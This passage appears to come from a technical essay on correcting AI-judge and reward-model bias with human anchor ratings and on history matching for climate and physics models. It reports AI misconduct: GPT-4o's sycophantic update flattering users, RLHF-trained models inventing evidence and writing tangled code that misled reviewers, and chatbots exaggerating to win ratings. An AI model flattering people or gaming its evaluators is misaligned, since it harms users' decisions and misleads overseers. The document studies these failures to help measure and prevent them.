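A poor judge can make the estimate less precise than one based on human ratings alone. If the differences had a standard deviation of 1.3, the standard error would be 0.092. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that multiplies the judge's scores by a constant λ in both parts of the formula. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, and with the best λ it is never less precise than human ratings alone, because setting λ to 0 ignores the judge.

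Modelling the discrepancy can still make the average more precise. Lyu and colleagues had human ratings for 10% of the items in two datasets. Using their corrected judge made the estimate as precise as 38–39% more human ratings would have, while the original judge helped little or made the estimate less precise.

### Why training needs more than the average

Subtracting 0.35 from every score corrects the average but, like any constant shift, has no effect on best-of-N or reinforcement learning.

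Suppose the judge overrates confident answers by 0.9 and underrates hedged ones by 0.2. If half the answers are of each kind, it overrates answers by 0.35 on average, as in the example. If people would rate a confident answer 3.2 and a hedged one 3.8, the judge gives them 4.1 and 3.6. The correction subtracts 0.35 from both, leaving 3.75 and 3.25, so the confident answer still scores higher even though people would rate it lower.

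*Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* has an even simpler example, a corrector that gives every answer the average human score. The average of its scores is exactly right, but its scores don't distinguish good answers from bad ones.

To fix the ranking, the developer needs the discrepancy for each kind of answer, as in the regression with features. The 200 anchors would be plenty if the developer had recorded confidence. Within each kind, the differences vary with a standard deviation of about 0.24, so with 100 anchors of each kind the developer could estimate the 0.9 and the 0.2 to within about 0.05. If nobody records confidence or anything correlated with it, the developer can estimate only the average discrepancy from the anchors.

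### Answers from a new policy

Now suppose training makes every answer confident. The old average correction of 0.35 is then too small, so the estimate of the new policy's quality is 0.55 too high. A correction that depends on confidence would still work if the judge overrates the new confident answers by the same 0.9.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) simulates a similar change for a judge that marks answers right or wrong. The judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If half of a model's answers are right, it accepts 60%, and the correction recovers the true share:

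(0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.50

This works even if only a quarter of the anchor answers are right, because the two error rates don't depend on the share of right answers. The average correction would fail in that case, because the judge accepts 45% of the anchor answers when 25% are right, and subtracting the 20-point difference from 60% gives 40%.

Optimization can change the judge's error rates because it favours wrong answers that the judge accepts. If half of the new policy's answers are right and the judge accepts 60% of the wrong ones, it accepts 75% of all the answers. The formula with the old error rates then estimates that 75% of the answers are right, instead of 50%.

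Landesberg and Narayan test whether a correction fitted on one policy's answers carries over to another policy. They collect trusted ratings of the second policy's answers to the same prompts and check whether the corrected scores are right on average. They divide any remaining error into a part that disappears with more labels from the original policy and a part due to the change of policy. The correction passed for a near-copy of the original model, a premium model and a model with a different prompt. For a deliberately unhelpful model, the corrected scores were 0.31 too high.

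The trusted ratings came from GPT-5, not people, and none of the policies had been optimized against the judge. Passing guarantees only that the average is correct, because errors on different kinds of answers can cancel out.

Other tests of corrections on new material are also discouraging. Lyu and colleagues report that their corrections transferred poorly between benchmarks in preliminary experiments. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) found that several judges looked reasonably well calibrated when it pooled subject areas, but pooling can hide errors within each area. Gaps in accuracy also predicted poorly whether recalibrating a judge for another area would help, although some of the study's labels were produced automatically.

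The human anchor set identifies the discrepancy only for the kinds of answers it contains, and only relative to the people who rated them, whose judgments may be mistaken. A set collected before training can't include the answers that the optimized policy will write, so the developer can either assume that the discrepancy stays the same or collect new ratings as training proceeds. If the differences between human and AI ratings have a standard deviation of 0.6, it takes about 280 human ratings to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.1 in the average difference. These ratings should be of answers that the current policy produces or that best-of-N selects, because a random sample of candidates wouldn't show the winner's curse.

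## The GPT-4o sycophancy update: when the human signal itself was off

Human ratings can correct a reward model only if the ratings are sound. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, after training it partly on users' approval. A small group of users had tried the update and liked it. OpenAI withdrew it within days because it flattered people, endorsed their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse.

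### What OpenAI changed and what its tests showed

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the company trains its models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

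In an invented example, an honest answer's reward starts 1.0 above a flattering answer's, and each of three changes shifts the difference by 0.4 in the flattering answer's favor. Any one change leaves the honest answer 0.6 ahead, but all three together put the flattering answer 0.2 ahead. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and neither account reports an experiment that removes the changes one at a time, so it is unclear how much the thumbs data contributed.

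OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed datasets, generally looked good, but none of those used to approve launches tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though none named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and began the release on Thursday, 24 April, finishing it the next day. By Sunday it had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began a full rollback that took about 24 hours.

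The A/B test suggests that the error came from the rater discrepancy, the gap G − H between considered judgment and the judgments people actually give. If the reward signals had predicted users' preferences poorly, users in the test would probably have disliked the answers, but they approved of them. The test couldn't expose the gap because it relied on the same kind of immediate approval as the new reward signal, just as an outside judge can't expose an error it shares with an ensemble.

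OpenAI concluded that the launch was a mistake. It committed to treating behaviour problems as grounds to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also committed to adding sycophancy tests, offering users an optional early trial and giving more weight to hands-on testing. In training, it planned to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily.

### Answers that convince people

OpenAI published no figures on how far users' approval differed from their considered judgment. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured such a gap on tasks with known answers. It distinguishes true correctness, the verdicts of people with limited time, and the automatic reward used in training, which correspond to G, H and r̂.

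They trained one small language model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten student programmers had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and source of the training reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after training |
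|---|---|---|
| Questions, votes from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, untimed human judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, the two simplest tests for each problem | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely improved correctness in any of the three cases. Instead, the models had learned to invent more convincing evidence and to write tangled programs that passed every test the reviewers thought of. The reviewers had made an effort. They used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's.

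*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) tested how well people resist persuasive falsehoods, using 266 common misconceptions. Five crowd workers without internet access compared two answers to each misconception, one that corrected it and one that convincingly agreed with it. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize. The workers hadn't stated the misconceptions themselves, so they had no personal reason to enjoy the agreement. The preference model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions.

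People who ask for advice about their own lives do have such a reason. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 800 people discuss a real past conflict with an AI that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions. On a seven-point scale, those who got endorsement rated themselves about one point more in the right and were half a point less willing to repair the relationship. Across this experiment and two others with imagined conflicts, people still rated the flattering replies 9–15% higher in quality.

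The evidence that ordinary preference data reward flattery is weaker. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an AI grader to score how strongly answers in three datasets validated the user. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, the preferred answer was more validating than the rejected one in 35.5% of pairs and less validating in 24.9%, a margin of 10.6 points. The margin was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which samples people from five countries. Much of the preference for validation appeared where the user's claim was valid, so agreeing was appropriate.

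A weak preference can still have a large effect on a policy. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes a result by Shapira and colleagues that the direction of the change depends on the covariance between agreement and reward under the starting policy. If each answer either agrees or corrects, and a share p of the answers agree, this covariance is

p(1 − p) × (average reward of agreeing answers − average reward of corrections)

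Suppose 55% of raters prefer an answer that agrees with the user over one that corrects them. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this gives a reward gap of 0.20. If the policy starts out giving both answers equally often and the KL penalty β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by e², or about 7.4, so 88% of its answers agree. Developers can look for such a gap before training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) does this by having public reward models score 64 agreeing and 64 corrective answers to each prompt that contains a user's mistaken belief.

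### Why more ratings don't reveal the gap

In Wen and colleagues' programming task, reviewers' verdicts correlated at 0.63 with each other but only 0.49 with the program's correctness. If the reviewers had made independent errors, only correctness would have linked their verdicts, and the correlation between them would have been 0.49², or 0.24. Most of their agreement therefore came from something else, such as relying on the same kinds of simple test.

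As with ensembles, averaging can't remove this shared error. If all reviewers are alike in these correlations, the average verdict of n reviewers has a correlation with correctness of

0.49 √n / √(1 + 0.63(n − 1))

That is 0.60 for ten reviewers and 0.62 for an unlimited number. An ensemble of reward models trained on those verdicts would have the same error. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* adds that shared working conditions may bias many raters in the same direction. Quality checks based on agreement would then miss the bias.

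Asking the same people again doesn't necessarily help either. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI, for three weeks. Those with an AI discussed personal topics with it every other day. The sycophantic group kept rating its conversations as more helpful than the neutral group did, and felt increasingly understood. But it reported less satisfaction with real-world social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The difference is small and comes from an exploratory measure, but it suggests a problem with OpenAI's plan to reward long-term satisfaction, because people can remain satisfied with an AI while something else in their lives gets slightly worse.

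### Slower ratings, hindsight and outcomes

To estimate the rater discrepancy, a developer needs a different kind of judgment, and the simplest way to get it is to give raters more time and information. For the passage questions, Wen and colleagues took the correct answers from panels of three to five people with no time limit. The passages average about 5,000 tokens, or roughly a quarter of an hour of reading per person, so each panel spends about an hour reading in total, compared with three minutes for a quick verdict. A developer could do this for a few hundred answers but would struggle to do it for a hundred thousand.

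Giving reviewers more time may not be enough. One of the reward models for these questions was trained on judgments made without a time limit, and training against it still raised the share of wrong answers that people accepted, from 41% to 65%. The reward model's own errors could explain part of that rise. Wen and colleagues didn't vary how long their reviewers had, so their study doesn't measure how much extra time would have helped.

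Another option is to ask people for a rating after they learn the outcome. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a shopping study with 200 participants. Each participant needed a product with a certain feature, such as an 8K screen, and had to rely on a chatbot to learn which products had it. They rated the chatbot after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating.

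| Chatbot trained on | Rating before outcome | Rating after outcome | Share who regretted buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Feedback after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The chatbots' immediate ratings were almost the same, but the rating of the one trained on immediate feedback fell by more than a point after people learned what they had bought. This is the most direct measurement of a rater discrepancy here, because the same people judged the same conversation twice.

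Hindsight was easy to include in training because a language model played the shopper, simulated the purchase and its outcome, and gave the feedback. Liang and colleagues argue that simulated hindsight can help even when the simulation is inaccurate. An immediate rating depends on what the person expects to happen, which the chatbot can influence by exaggerating. If the simulator predicts the outcome without using the chatbot's claims, exaggeration can't make the predicted outcome look better. Other errors in the simulation can still reward bad advice, and simulating the migraine case would require knowing whether the supplement works.

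Developers can also wait to ask for feedback until people have seen real consequences. *What are you optimizing for?* (2021) suggests showing people a summary of a month's recommendations and asking how well it matches their goals. Anthropic, Claude's developer, reported that thumbs-up rates from Claude users were above average for conversations that could distort people's beliefs, values or actions. The rates were below average when users appeared to have acted on the advice or adopted the model's value judgments. Users who gave feedback may be unrepresentative, and the two groups of conversations may differ in other ways.

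Such evidence is also scarce. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), the paper behind Anthropic's report, signs that a user had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018% of 1.5 million conversations, or about 270. At that rate, collecting 10,000 examples would take about 56 million conversations. The true rate is probably higher, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

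Measuring outcomes in people's lives avoids relying on their opinion of the AI, but it takes the most time and participants. Ibrahim and colleagues needed three weeks and more than a thousand people to detect a difference of 0.19 points. Each person had about ten conversations, so the result can't show which answer caused the harm. Such outcomes are better suited to deciding whether to release a model than to scoring individual answers. *SPHERE* (2025), a guide to evaluating human–AI systems, points out that shorter trials have their own bias because people may respond to a system's novelty.

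When advice has a quick, checkable result, judging it in hindsight offers the best balance of cost and evidence. For personal advice, a developer could collect slow, informed ratings on a small sample and reserve outcome studies for major model changes.

### Whether considered judgment has one value

All of these methods seem to assume that people already have a considered judgment to measure. That assumption may be wrong, and the evidence for the rater discrepancy partly counts against it.

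The people who supply preference data differ, and so do the questions they are asked. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters favoured validation by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators disfavoured it by 2.3 points. Chatbot Arena's voters pick a winner between two models, while Community Alignment's annotators take part in a study of diverse values. Defining G separately for each group would account for differences between people, but not for preferences they form only when asked, because a different question could have produced a different preference.

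Reflection doesn't lead to a unique answer either. Suppose one group of migraine patients reads the studies before comparing the two answers, and 38% prefer the long one. Another group spends the same time talking to patients who have tried the supplement, and 57% prefer it. In log-odds, considered judgment is −0.5 for the first group and 0.3 for the second. With H at 1.0, the rater discrepancy is either −1.5 or −0.7. Recruiting more patients would make both estimates more precise but wouldn't show which kind of reflection to use.

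The AI can also change the judgment. In Cheng and colleagues' live experiment, everyone discussed their conflict for eight rounds, but their views of who was right depended on which AI they had talked to. A neutral AI wouldn't provide an obvious baseline, because people often took neutral replies as endorsement. Waiting may not undo the influence either, since Claude users who had adopted false beliefs and appeared to act on them continued to rate those conversations favourably. If a policy changes people's considered judgment, G depends on the policy it is meant to evaluate.

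These arguments rule out treating G − H as a fixed quantity that better measurement will eventually reveal. But statisticians who work with simulators don't need the discrepancy to have a fixed value. mogp-emulator's documentation states that the discrepancy has no "true" value and is a tool for representing a very complex difference simply. It advises modellers to decide which features of the difference they care about before assessing it.

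A developer could do the same with the migraine answers by treating both kinds of reflection as reasonable and stating the discrepancy as −1.1 ± 0.4. Adding this to the raters' 1.0 gives −0.1 ± 0.4, which favours neither answer. The developer has no good reason to reward the policy for writing the long answer, even though 73% of raters chose it.

Even with this reply, the developer has to choose a standard. A climate modeller can check a stated discrepancy against later temperature measurements, which don't depend on how the modeller defined the discrepancy. A developer can check a stated rater discrepancy only against the judgments of particular people, given particular information, at a particular time. The choice matters little when every reasonable standard agrees, as with the shopper whose screen isn't 8K. It matters far more in a quarrel between friends, where the developer has to state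 whose judgment counts and whether to collect it before or after those people talk to the AI. OpenAI already had a written standard, its Model Spec, which explicitly discourages sycophancy, but it approved the GPT-4o update without testing whether the model met that part of it.

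## The NEMO ocean model: ruling out settings instead of optimizing

Climate modellers have to decide how much error to accept whenever they tune a model. NEMO, the ocean component of many climate models, has settings whose right values nobody knows, such as how strongly turbulence mixes the upper ocean. Modellers often adjust one or two settings at a time by hand, or use a program that minimizes the difference between the model's output and observations. In *Tuning without over-tuning*, Williamson, Blaker and Sinha (2017) instead recommend history matching, which discards only the settings that clearly can't reproduce the observations.

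History matching began in the oil industry. A reservoir simulator computes the pressure and production of each well from properties of the rock, such as its permeability (Cumming and Goldstein, 2008, *Bayes Linear Uncertainty Analysis for Oil Reservoirs Based on Multiscale Computer Experiments*). Engineers look for rock properties with which the simulator reproduces a field's production history. Craig, Goldstein and colleagues (1996) developed a statistical method for this search in *Bayes linear strategies for matching hydrocarbon reservoir history*.

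In *Galaxy Formation*, Vernon, Goldstein and Bower (2010) applied the method to Galform, a program that simulates the growth of about a million galaxies. Galform has 16 uncertain parameters, and trying five values of each in every combination would take more than 100 billion runs. They used emulators to narrow the search to 0.26% of the original parameter space. Bower, Vernon and colleagues (2010) report in *The Parameter Space of Galaxy Formation* that many settings in that region, including one the field already used, matched the data equally well.

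### How close is close enough

Williamson and colleagues illustrate the problem with the Atlantic overturning circulation, which carries warm water north near the surface and cold water south at depth. Suppose its measured strength is 17.5 million cubic metres per second, with a standard error of 1.5. Two standard errors on either side give a range of 14.5 to 20.5. Even for an otherwise perfect model, a result of 22 would be too far from the observations, and the model would need tuning. A result of 15 would not require tuning, because the true value could be 15, and tuning the model to 17.5 might move it away from the truth.

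Williamson and colleagues call this over-tuning: matching the chosen measurements more closely than their uncertainty justifies. It can also do harm elsewhere, because a change that improves one output alters others, including some that nobody has measured. The deep ocean takes several thousand years to settle, far longer than modellers can run NEMO, so an optimizer may select settings that make a drifting ocean pass through the observed values just as the run stops.

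Real models also have structural errors. The grid in NEMO's two-degree version, for example, is so coarse that the model can put the Gulf Stream in the right place only for the wrong physical reasons. Modellers rarely know how large such errors are, and they tune partly to find out which errors better settings would remove. Williamson and colleagues therefore use a tolerance to error, which is the mismatch beyond observation error that modellers agree to accept. The tolerance depends on what the model is for, so a centre that makes projections for Europe will tolerate less error in the North Atlantic than one that studies the Asian monsoon. But no centre can justify demanding a closer match than the uncertainty in the observations allows.

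### From 400 runs to a smaller space

Williamson and colleagues varied 21 of NEMO's settings over ranges that they chose after discussions with one of its developers. The method has six steps:

1. Choose metrics that modellers consider important, that have a stated uncertainty and that change enough when the settings change. The first metrics were the ocean's global mean temperature at eight depths, from 5 to 4,250 metres.
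2. Run the model at well-spread settings. The team ran 400 simulations of 150 years each, changing all the settings at once. They used a Latin hypercube, a design that divides each setting's range into equal intervals and samples every interval once.
3. Fit an emulator to each metric.
4. Calculate how implausible each combination is, given the emulators' predictions and all the uncertainties.
5. Discard the combinations that are too implausible. The others form the not-ruled-out space.
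6. Run the model again within that space, fit new emulators and repeat. Each round is called a wave.

To check the emulators, the team split the 400 runs into 25 groups of 16 and predicted each group using only the others. For temperature at 5 metres, about 5% of the runs fell more than two standard deviations from the prediction, as expected if the stated uncertainty is right.

Repetition is important because emulators are more accurate where runs are close together. The first wave spreads 400 runs over the whole space, including regions where the simulated ocean is nothing like the real one. Each later wave puts another 400 runs into a much smaller region. The modellers also don't need every metric at the start, since failing on temperature rules out a setting however well it does on salinity.

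### The implausibility formula

Let z be the observed value of a metric and m(x) the emulator's prediction at settings x. The implausibility is:

I(x) = |z − m(x)| / √(V_obs + V_disc + V_em)

The three variances describe the error in the observation, the discrepancy between the model and reality, and the emulator's uncertainty about the model. They add up because the gap z − m(x) is the sum of three errors:

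z − m(x) = (observation − truth) + (truth − model) + (model − emulator)

If these errors are independent, the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances. Modellers who use a tolerance to error replace V_disc with the square of that tolerance.

The usual cutoff is I = 3. For any distribution with a single peak, at least 95% of the probability lies within three standard deviations of the mean, so the cutoff doesn't require normally distributed errors. This cutoff is more lenient than the two-standard-error range in the circulation example. The table shows how the implausibility of predictions of 15 and 22 changes as each kind of uncertainty is added to the formula. The tolerance of 1.5 and the emulator uncertainty of 2 are invented.

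| Uncertainty included | Prediction of 15 | Prediction of 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Observation and tolerance | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Observation, tolerance and emulator | 0.9 | 1.5 |

With observation error alone, 22 is exactly on the boundary. If the modeller also allows for an imperfect model and an uncertain emulator, the setting is clearly not ruled out.

With several metrics, the modeller must also decide how many a setting may fail. In the first two waves, Williamson and colleagues discarded a setting only if at least three metrics had an implausibility above 3. They were cautious because the temperature data didn't include an uncertainty for the global means. They estimated it from typical measurement errors and the number of measurements, but considered the estimates very unlikely to be accurate. They set the tolerance equal to the observation error because they had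 no better information about structural error. At a depth of 5 metres, where the observed mean is 18.15°C with a standard deviation of 0.051°C, a setting therefore fails this metric if it misses the mean by more than about 0.22°C, plus an allowance for the emulator.

### Why a low implausibility can mean ignorance

*Emulation and History Matching using the hmer Package* (Iskauskas, Vernon and colleagues, 2022) explains that a setting can have a low implausibility either because the prediction is close to the observation or because the uncertainty is large. Minimizing implausibility can therefore lead to the settings where the emulator's predictions are most uncertain.

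Suppose again that the observed circulation is 17.5, with a standard error of 1.5 and a tolerance of 1.5. At setting A the emulator predicts 19, with a standard deviation of 0.3. At setting B, far from any run, it predicts 24, with a standard deviation of 10. The implausibilities are 0.70 for A and 0.64 for B, so an optimizer would choose B, even though the circulation predicted there is much too strong.

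A modeller using history matching keeps both settings and runs the model near B in the next wave. If the result really is 24, the emulator's uncertainty there almost disappears, the implausibility rises to 3.1, and the modeller rules out B. Developers who use a pessimistic reward model instead mark down answers whose scores are uncertain.

The statistician Richard Wilkinson, who refereed the NEMO paper, blamed the formula rather than optimization for the choice of B. In his report, *Interactive comment on “Tuning without over-tuning”* (2016), he recommends adding the logarithm of the total variance to the squared implausibility, as a normal log-likelihood would. A then scores 2.0 and B 5.1, which makes A the better setting, since lower scores are better. But climate modellers often minimize distances scaled by uncertainty without this correction, and minimizing even the corrected score gives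 only one setting when many may be acceptable.

A low implausibility also doesn't show how well a setting reproduces outputs that weren't among the metrics. Williamson and colleagues therefore avoid calling the surviving settings good or even plausible.

### What three waves did to NEMO

The second wave added temperature at two more depths and salinity at five. The third used the same metrics, but two failures were now enough to discard a setting.

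| Wave | Metrics | Failures needed to discard a setting | Original space remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 temperatures | 3 | 22.5% |
| 2 | 10 temperatures, 5 salinities | 3 | 4% |
| 3 | 10 temperatures, 5 salinities | 2 | 1.5% |

Part of the reduction in the third wave comes from the stricter rule, not from better emulators. The final 1.5% is also a looser constraint than it sounds, because with 21 settings, shortening every range by 18% would reduce the volume just as much. However, the surviving region isn't a simple box, and the data constrain some settings much more than others. For example, acceptable runs needed fairly weak horizontal mixing by eddies.

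The first wave used only temperature, yet the surviving runs also had much more realistic salinity. This is encouraging, because we would have no reason to expect better salinity if the settings matched temperature only through errors that cancelled out.

NEMO's standard configuration passed the first wave but was ruled out in the second. Its global mean temperature was more than 8 standard deviations too warm at about 300 metres and up to 12 too cold between 1,500 and 1,800 metres. The surface was more than 12 standard deviations too salty. These figures are large partly because scientists know the global means so precisely. At 1,500 to 1,800 metres, one standard deviation of the observations is about 0.03°C, so an error of 12 standard deviations is only a few tenths of a degree.

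After the third wave, many runs had surface salinity much closer to the observations, and below 1,000 metres temperature errors were generally within 5 standard deviations. Errors above 3 standard deviations could remain because the rule allowed one failed metric, included the emulator's uncertainty and didn't check every depth.

A model can also get the global mean right by being too warm in the tropics and too cold near the poles. To check for this, the team calculated the typical error across the map at each depth, and found that improving the global means had generally not introduced large regional errors. In one representative run, large temperature and salinity errors in the eastern North Atlantic at 1,405 metres shrank substantially, while some errors in the Southern Hemisphere grew slightly. Researchers had tested the standard configuration far more extensively than any of the new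 ones, so Williamson and colleagues advise checking other features of the surviving runs before using them.

The three waves took 1,200 runs, or 180,000 simulated years. That many runs of a finer model would take too much computation, but runs of a coarser version can help to emulate it. With only 32 runs of NEMO's one-degree version, the team could rule out 37% of its parameter space. When they started from the two-degree emulator and used the 32 runs to learn how the two versions differed, they could rule out 74%.

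### Errors that no setting removes

Some of NEMO's errors hardly depended on the settings. Almost every combination made the upper 300 metres too warm, and almost none made the water below 2,000 metres too salty. The map of surface temperature errors also looked broadly the same throughout the ensembles. Williamson and colleagues suggest that structural faults may be the cause, but the errors could also come from parts of the simulation that they didn't vary, such as the sea ice or the winds and air temperatures that drive the ocean.

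The clearest sign of structural error is an empty not-ruled-out space. If modellers trust their uncertainty estimates for the observations and the emulator, an empty space means no setting in the ranges they searched can match the metrics within the tolerance. They can then improve the model, accept a larger error or exclude a faulty target.

The machine with friction shows how this works. The modeller's formula is y = βx, with a true slope of 0.65, and the machine delivers 0.62 at an effort of 1 and 2.17 at an effort of 4. Suppose the combined standard deviation is 0.015 for both measurements. The first measurement rules out slopes outside the range of about 0.57 to 0.66, and the second rules out those outside 0.53 to 0.55. These ranges don't overlap, so the straight line must be wrong.

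If the modeller doubles the standard deviation to 0.03, slopes from 0.53 to 0.56 are no longer ruled out, but the true slope still is. The modeller might then wrongly conclude that the formula is adequate and the slope is about 0.55. To keep the true slope, the modeller has to know that friction matters more at high effort. With a standard deviation of 0.15 at an effort of 4 and 0.015 at an effort of 1, slopes from 0.57 to 0.65 remain.

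So history matching doesn't resolve the ambiguity between parameters and discrepancy. It gives a range of slopes instead of one estimate, but the range includes the true slope only if the modeller allows for enough error where the model is wrong.

### The dispute with Bayesian calibration

Kennedy and O'Hagan's Bayesian calibration allows for the same three kinds of uncertainty. It starts with a prior distribution for the best setting and updates it with the data. Williamson and colleagues object that this is still a form of optimization, because it assumes one best setting exists and looks for it.

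Wilkinson found the paper "too dismissive" of the Bayesian method. He argued that a Bayesian could reproduce history matching by giving every setting the same prior probability and using a likelihood that is constant below the implausibility cut and zero above it. On this view, the problems that Williamson and colleagues describe come from unsuitable likelihoods, and a more cautious likelihood would avoid them.

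Another referee also considered the method essentially Bayesian. In a reply under the same title as Wilkinson's report, Williamson (2016) points out that posterior probabilities have to add up to 1 even if no setting fits. Suppose there are only two settings, one 10 standard deviations from an observation and the other 11. With normal errors and equal prior probabilities, the first is e^((121 − 100)/2), or about 36,000, times as probable as the second, so its posterior probability is 99.997%. History matching rules out both settings because neither is acceptably close to the observation.

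This is a good reason to check a posterior before trusting it, but it doesn't show that the Bayesian method is wrong. Anyone who compared the favoured setting's output with the data would notice an error of 10 standard deviations. With Wilkinson's cautious likelihood, both settings would have zero likelihood, so there would be no posterior to report, which is just as clear a warning.

In his reply to Wilkinson, Williamson (2016) notes that a flat posterior means the best setting is equally likely to be anywhere in the region of surviving settings. Under history matching, these are only the settings that nobody has yet been able to rule out. This avoids an assumption that the modeller may not believe, but it also means the modeller can report only the range of projections from these settings, not how likely each projection is.

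Van Dyk (2010), in *Comment on Article by Vernon et al.*, suggests weighting each surviving setting in the galaxy study by its posterior density or likelihood to get probabilities. In their reply, *Rejoinder* (2010), Vernon, Goldstein and Bower accept that calibration can be useful once history matching has shown that the model is accurate enough. They recommend doing the history match first because it removes most of the space calibration would otherwise have to search.

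Two other discussants, Lawrence and Higdon, tried a full Bayesian calibration on runs from the second galaxy wave. It gave a smaller region, but Vernon and colleagues point out that some runs outside it matched the data acceptably. The comparison wasn't quite fair, because Lawrence and Higdon fixed the size of the discrepancy, while Vernon and colleagues let it vary over a range agreed with an expert and discarded a setting only if it failed for every value in that range.

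Van Dyk's more serious objection is that an expert chooses the size of the discrepancy, and that size alone could decide whether Galform passes. Vernon and colleagues reply that only an expert can judge whether such a model is adequate, and that the discrepancy in their study represents what the expert would accept. If no run had been acceptable, they would have raised the tolerance until some were, and the tolerance required would have shown how inadequate the model was.

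That is a reasonable use of the number, but it confirms that history matching needs a discrepancy variance as much as Bayesian calibration does. Bower and colleagues chose theirs by drawing test curves for the number of galaxies at each brightness and asking themselves which they would comfortably reject. The resulting tolerance made their existing model just acceptable. This suited their aim of finding settings at least as good as the existing ones, but with such a tolerance they could hardly have found the model inadequate.

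### A toy climate with known settings

Nobody knows the right settings for the real ocean, so it is hard to tell whether history matching has kept them. Lguensat, Deshayes and colleagues (2022), in *Semi-automatic tuning of coupled climate models with multiple intrinsic timescales*, tested the method on the two-scale Lorenz 96 model, a simple set of chaotic equations. It has 36 slow variables, which stand for the ocean, each linked to 10 fast ones, which stand for the atmosphere. They generated the "observations" by running the model itself with known values of its four parameters, so there was no structural error.

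Even in these ideal conditions, the researchers found that modellers should use physical knowledge to choose the starting ranges and test other design choices carefully. They also tuned the slow and fast parts separately, as climate centres often do, and found that more than one set of parameters could be plausible.

The equations show one way this can happen. Apart from a constant forcing F, the equation for each slow variable contains the parameters only in the term

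−(hc/b) × (sum of its fast variables)

The true values (h = 1, c = 10, b = 10) and the setting h = 2, c = 5, b = 10 both make hc/b equal to 1. If the modeller supplies the fast variables from outside and simulates only the slow ones, these two settings give exactly the same output, so no number of waves can separate them. The equations for the fast variables contain c and b in other combinations, so observations of the whole system can provide information that observations of the slow variables alone can't.

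### Two models of particle collisions

Iskauskas, Knobbe and colleagues (2026) applied history matching to particle physics in *Robust Calibration of Non-Perturbative Models with History Matching*. When electrons and positrons collide at high energy, they can produce quarks and gluons, which then form the particles that detectors record. Physicists can't calculate how these particles form from first principles, so they use models with adjustable parameters. The team tuned two such models, AHADIC with 19 parameters and PYTHIA with 23, to 432 measurements from experiments at CERN's former electron–positron collider.

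Because neighbouring measurements are closely related, the team emulated only 127 of the 432 for AHADIC and 185 for PYTHIA. They then checked the final runs against all 432, and the runs matched at least 390.

AHADIC took three waves and PYTHIA five. By a rough estimate, the remaining region was 1/2,000 of the original volume for AHADIC and less than a trillionth for PYTHIA. As with NEMO, these fractions make the narrowing look more dramatic than it was. If every range had shrunk equally, AHADIC's parameters would have kept about 67% of their original ranges and PYTHIA's about 28%.

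For some pairs of AHADIC's parameters, the acceptable settings clustered in two separate places. For one pair, they formed a banana shape with a peak at each end. An optimizer that found one peak could easily have missed the other and reported too small an uncertainty. Iskauskas and colleagues instead ran the models with many surviving settings and used the spread of the results as the uncertainty in the predictions. AHADIC and PYTHIA gave nearly the same results for most measures of a collision's overall shape. They differed more on the energies of particles containing b quarks, where AHADIC's wider spread included the data and PYTHIA's fell slightly below the data in the middle of the range.

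The team still had to choose a discrepancy. They estimated the random variation between simulations from repeated runs, but to account for the models' imperfections, they added an error of 1% to 3% of each measurement, and they say such a figure is hard to derive. Neither space ended up empty. If one had, the team might have considered whether the discrepancy was much too small and started again with a larger one.

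## The CAM6 atmosphere model: tolerating or excluding structural error

When no setting of a model matches the observations, modellers often accept a larger error and search again. In *A Self-Diagnosing Structural Error-Aware Parameter Estimation Method for Earth System Models*, Yang, Semie and colleagues (2026) argue that this can rule out good settings and keep bad ones. Their method looks for observations that the model can't match, drops them and fits the parameters to the rest.

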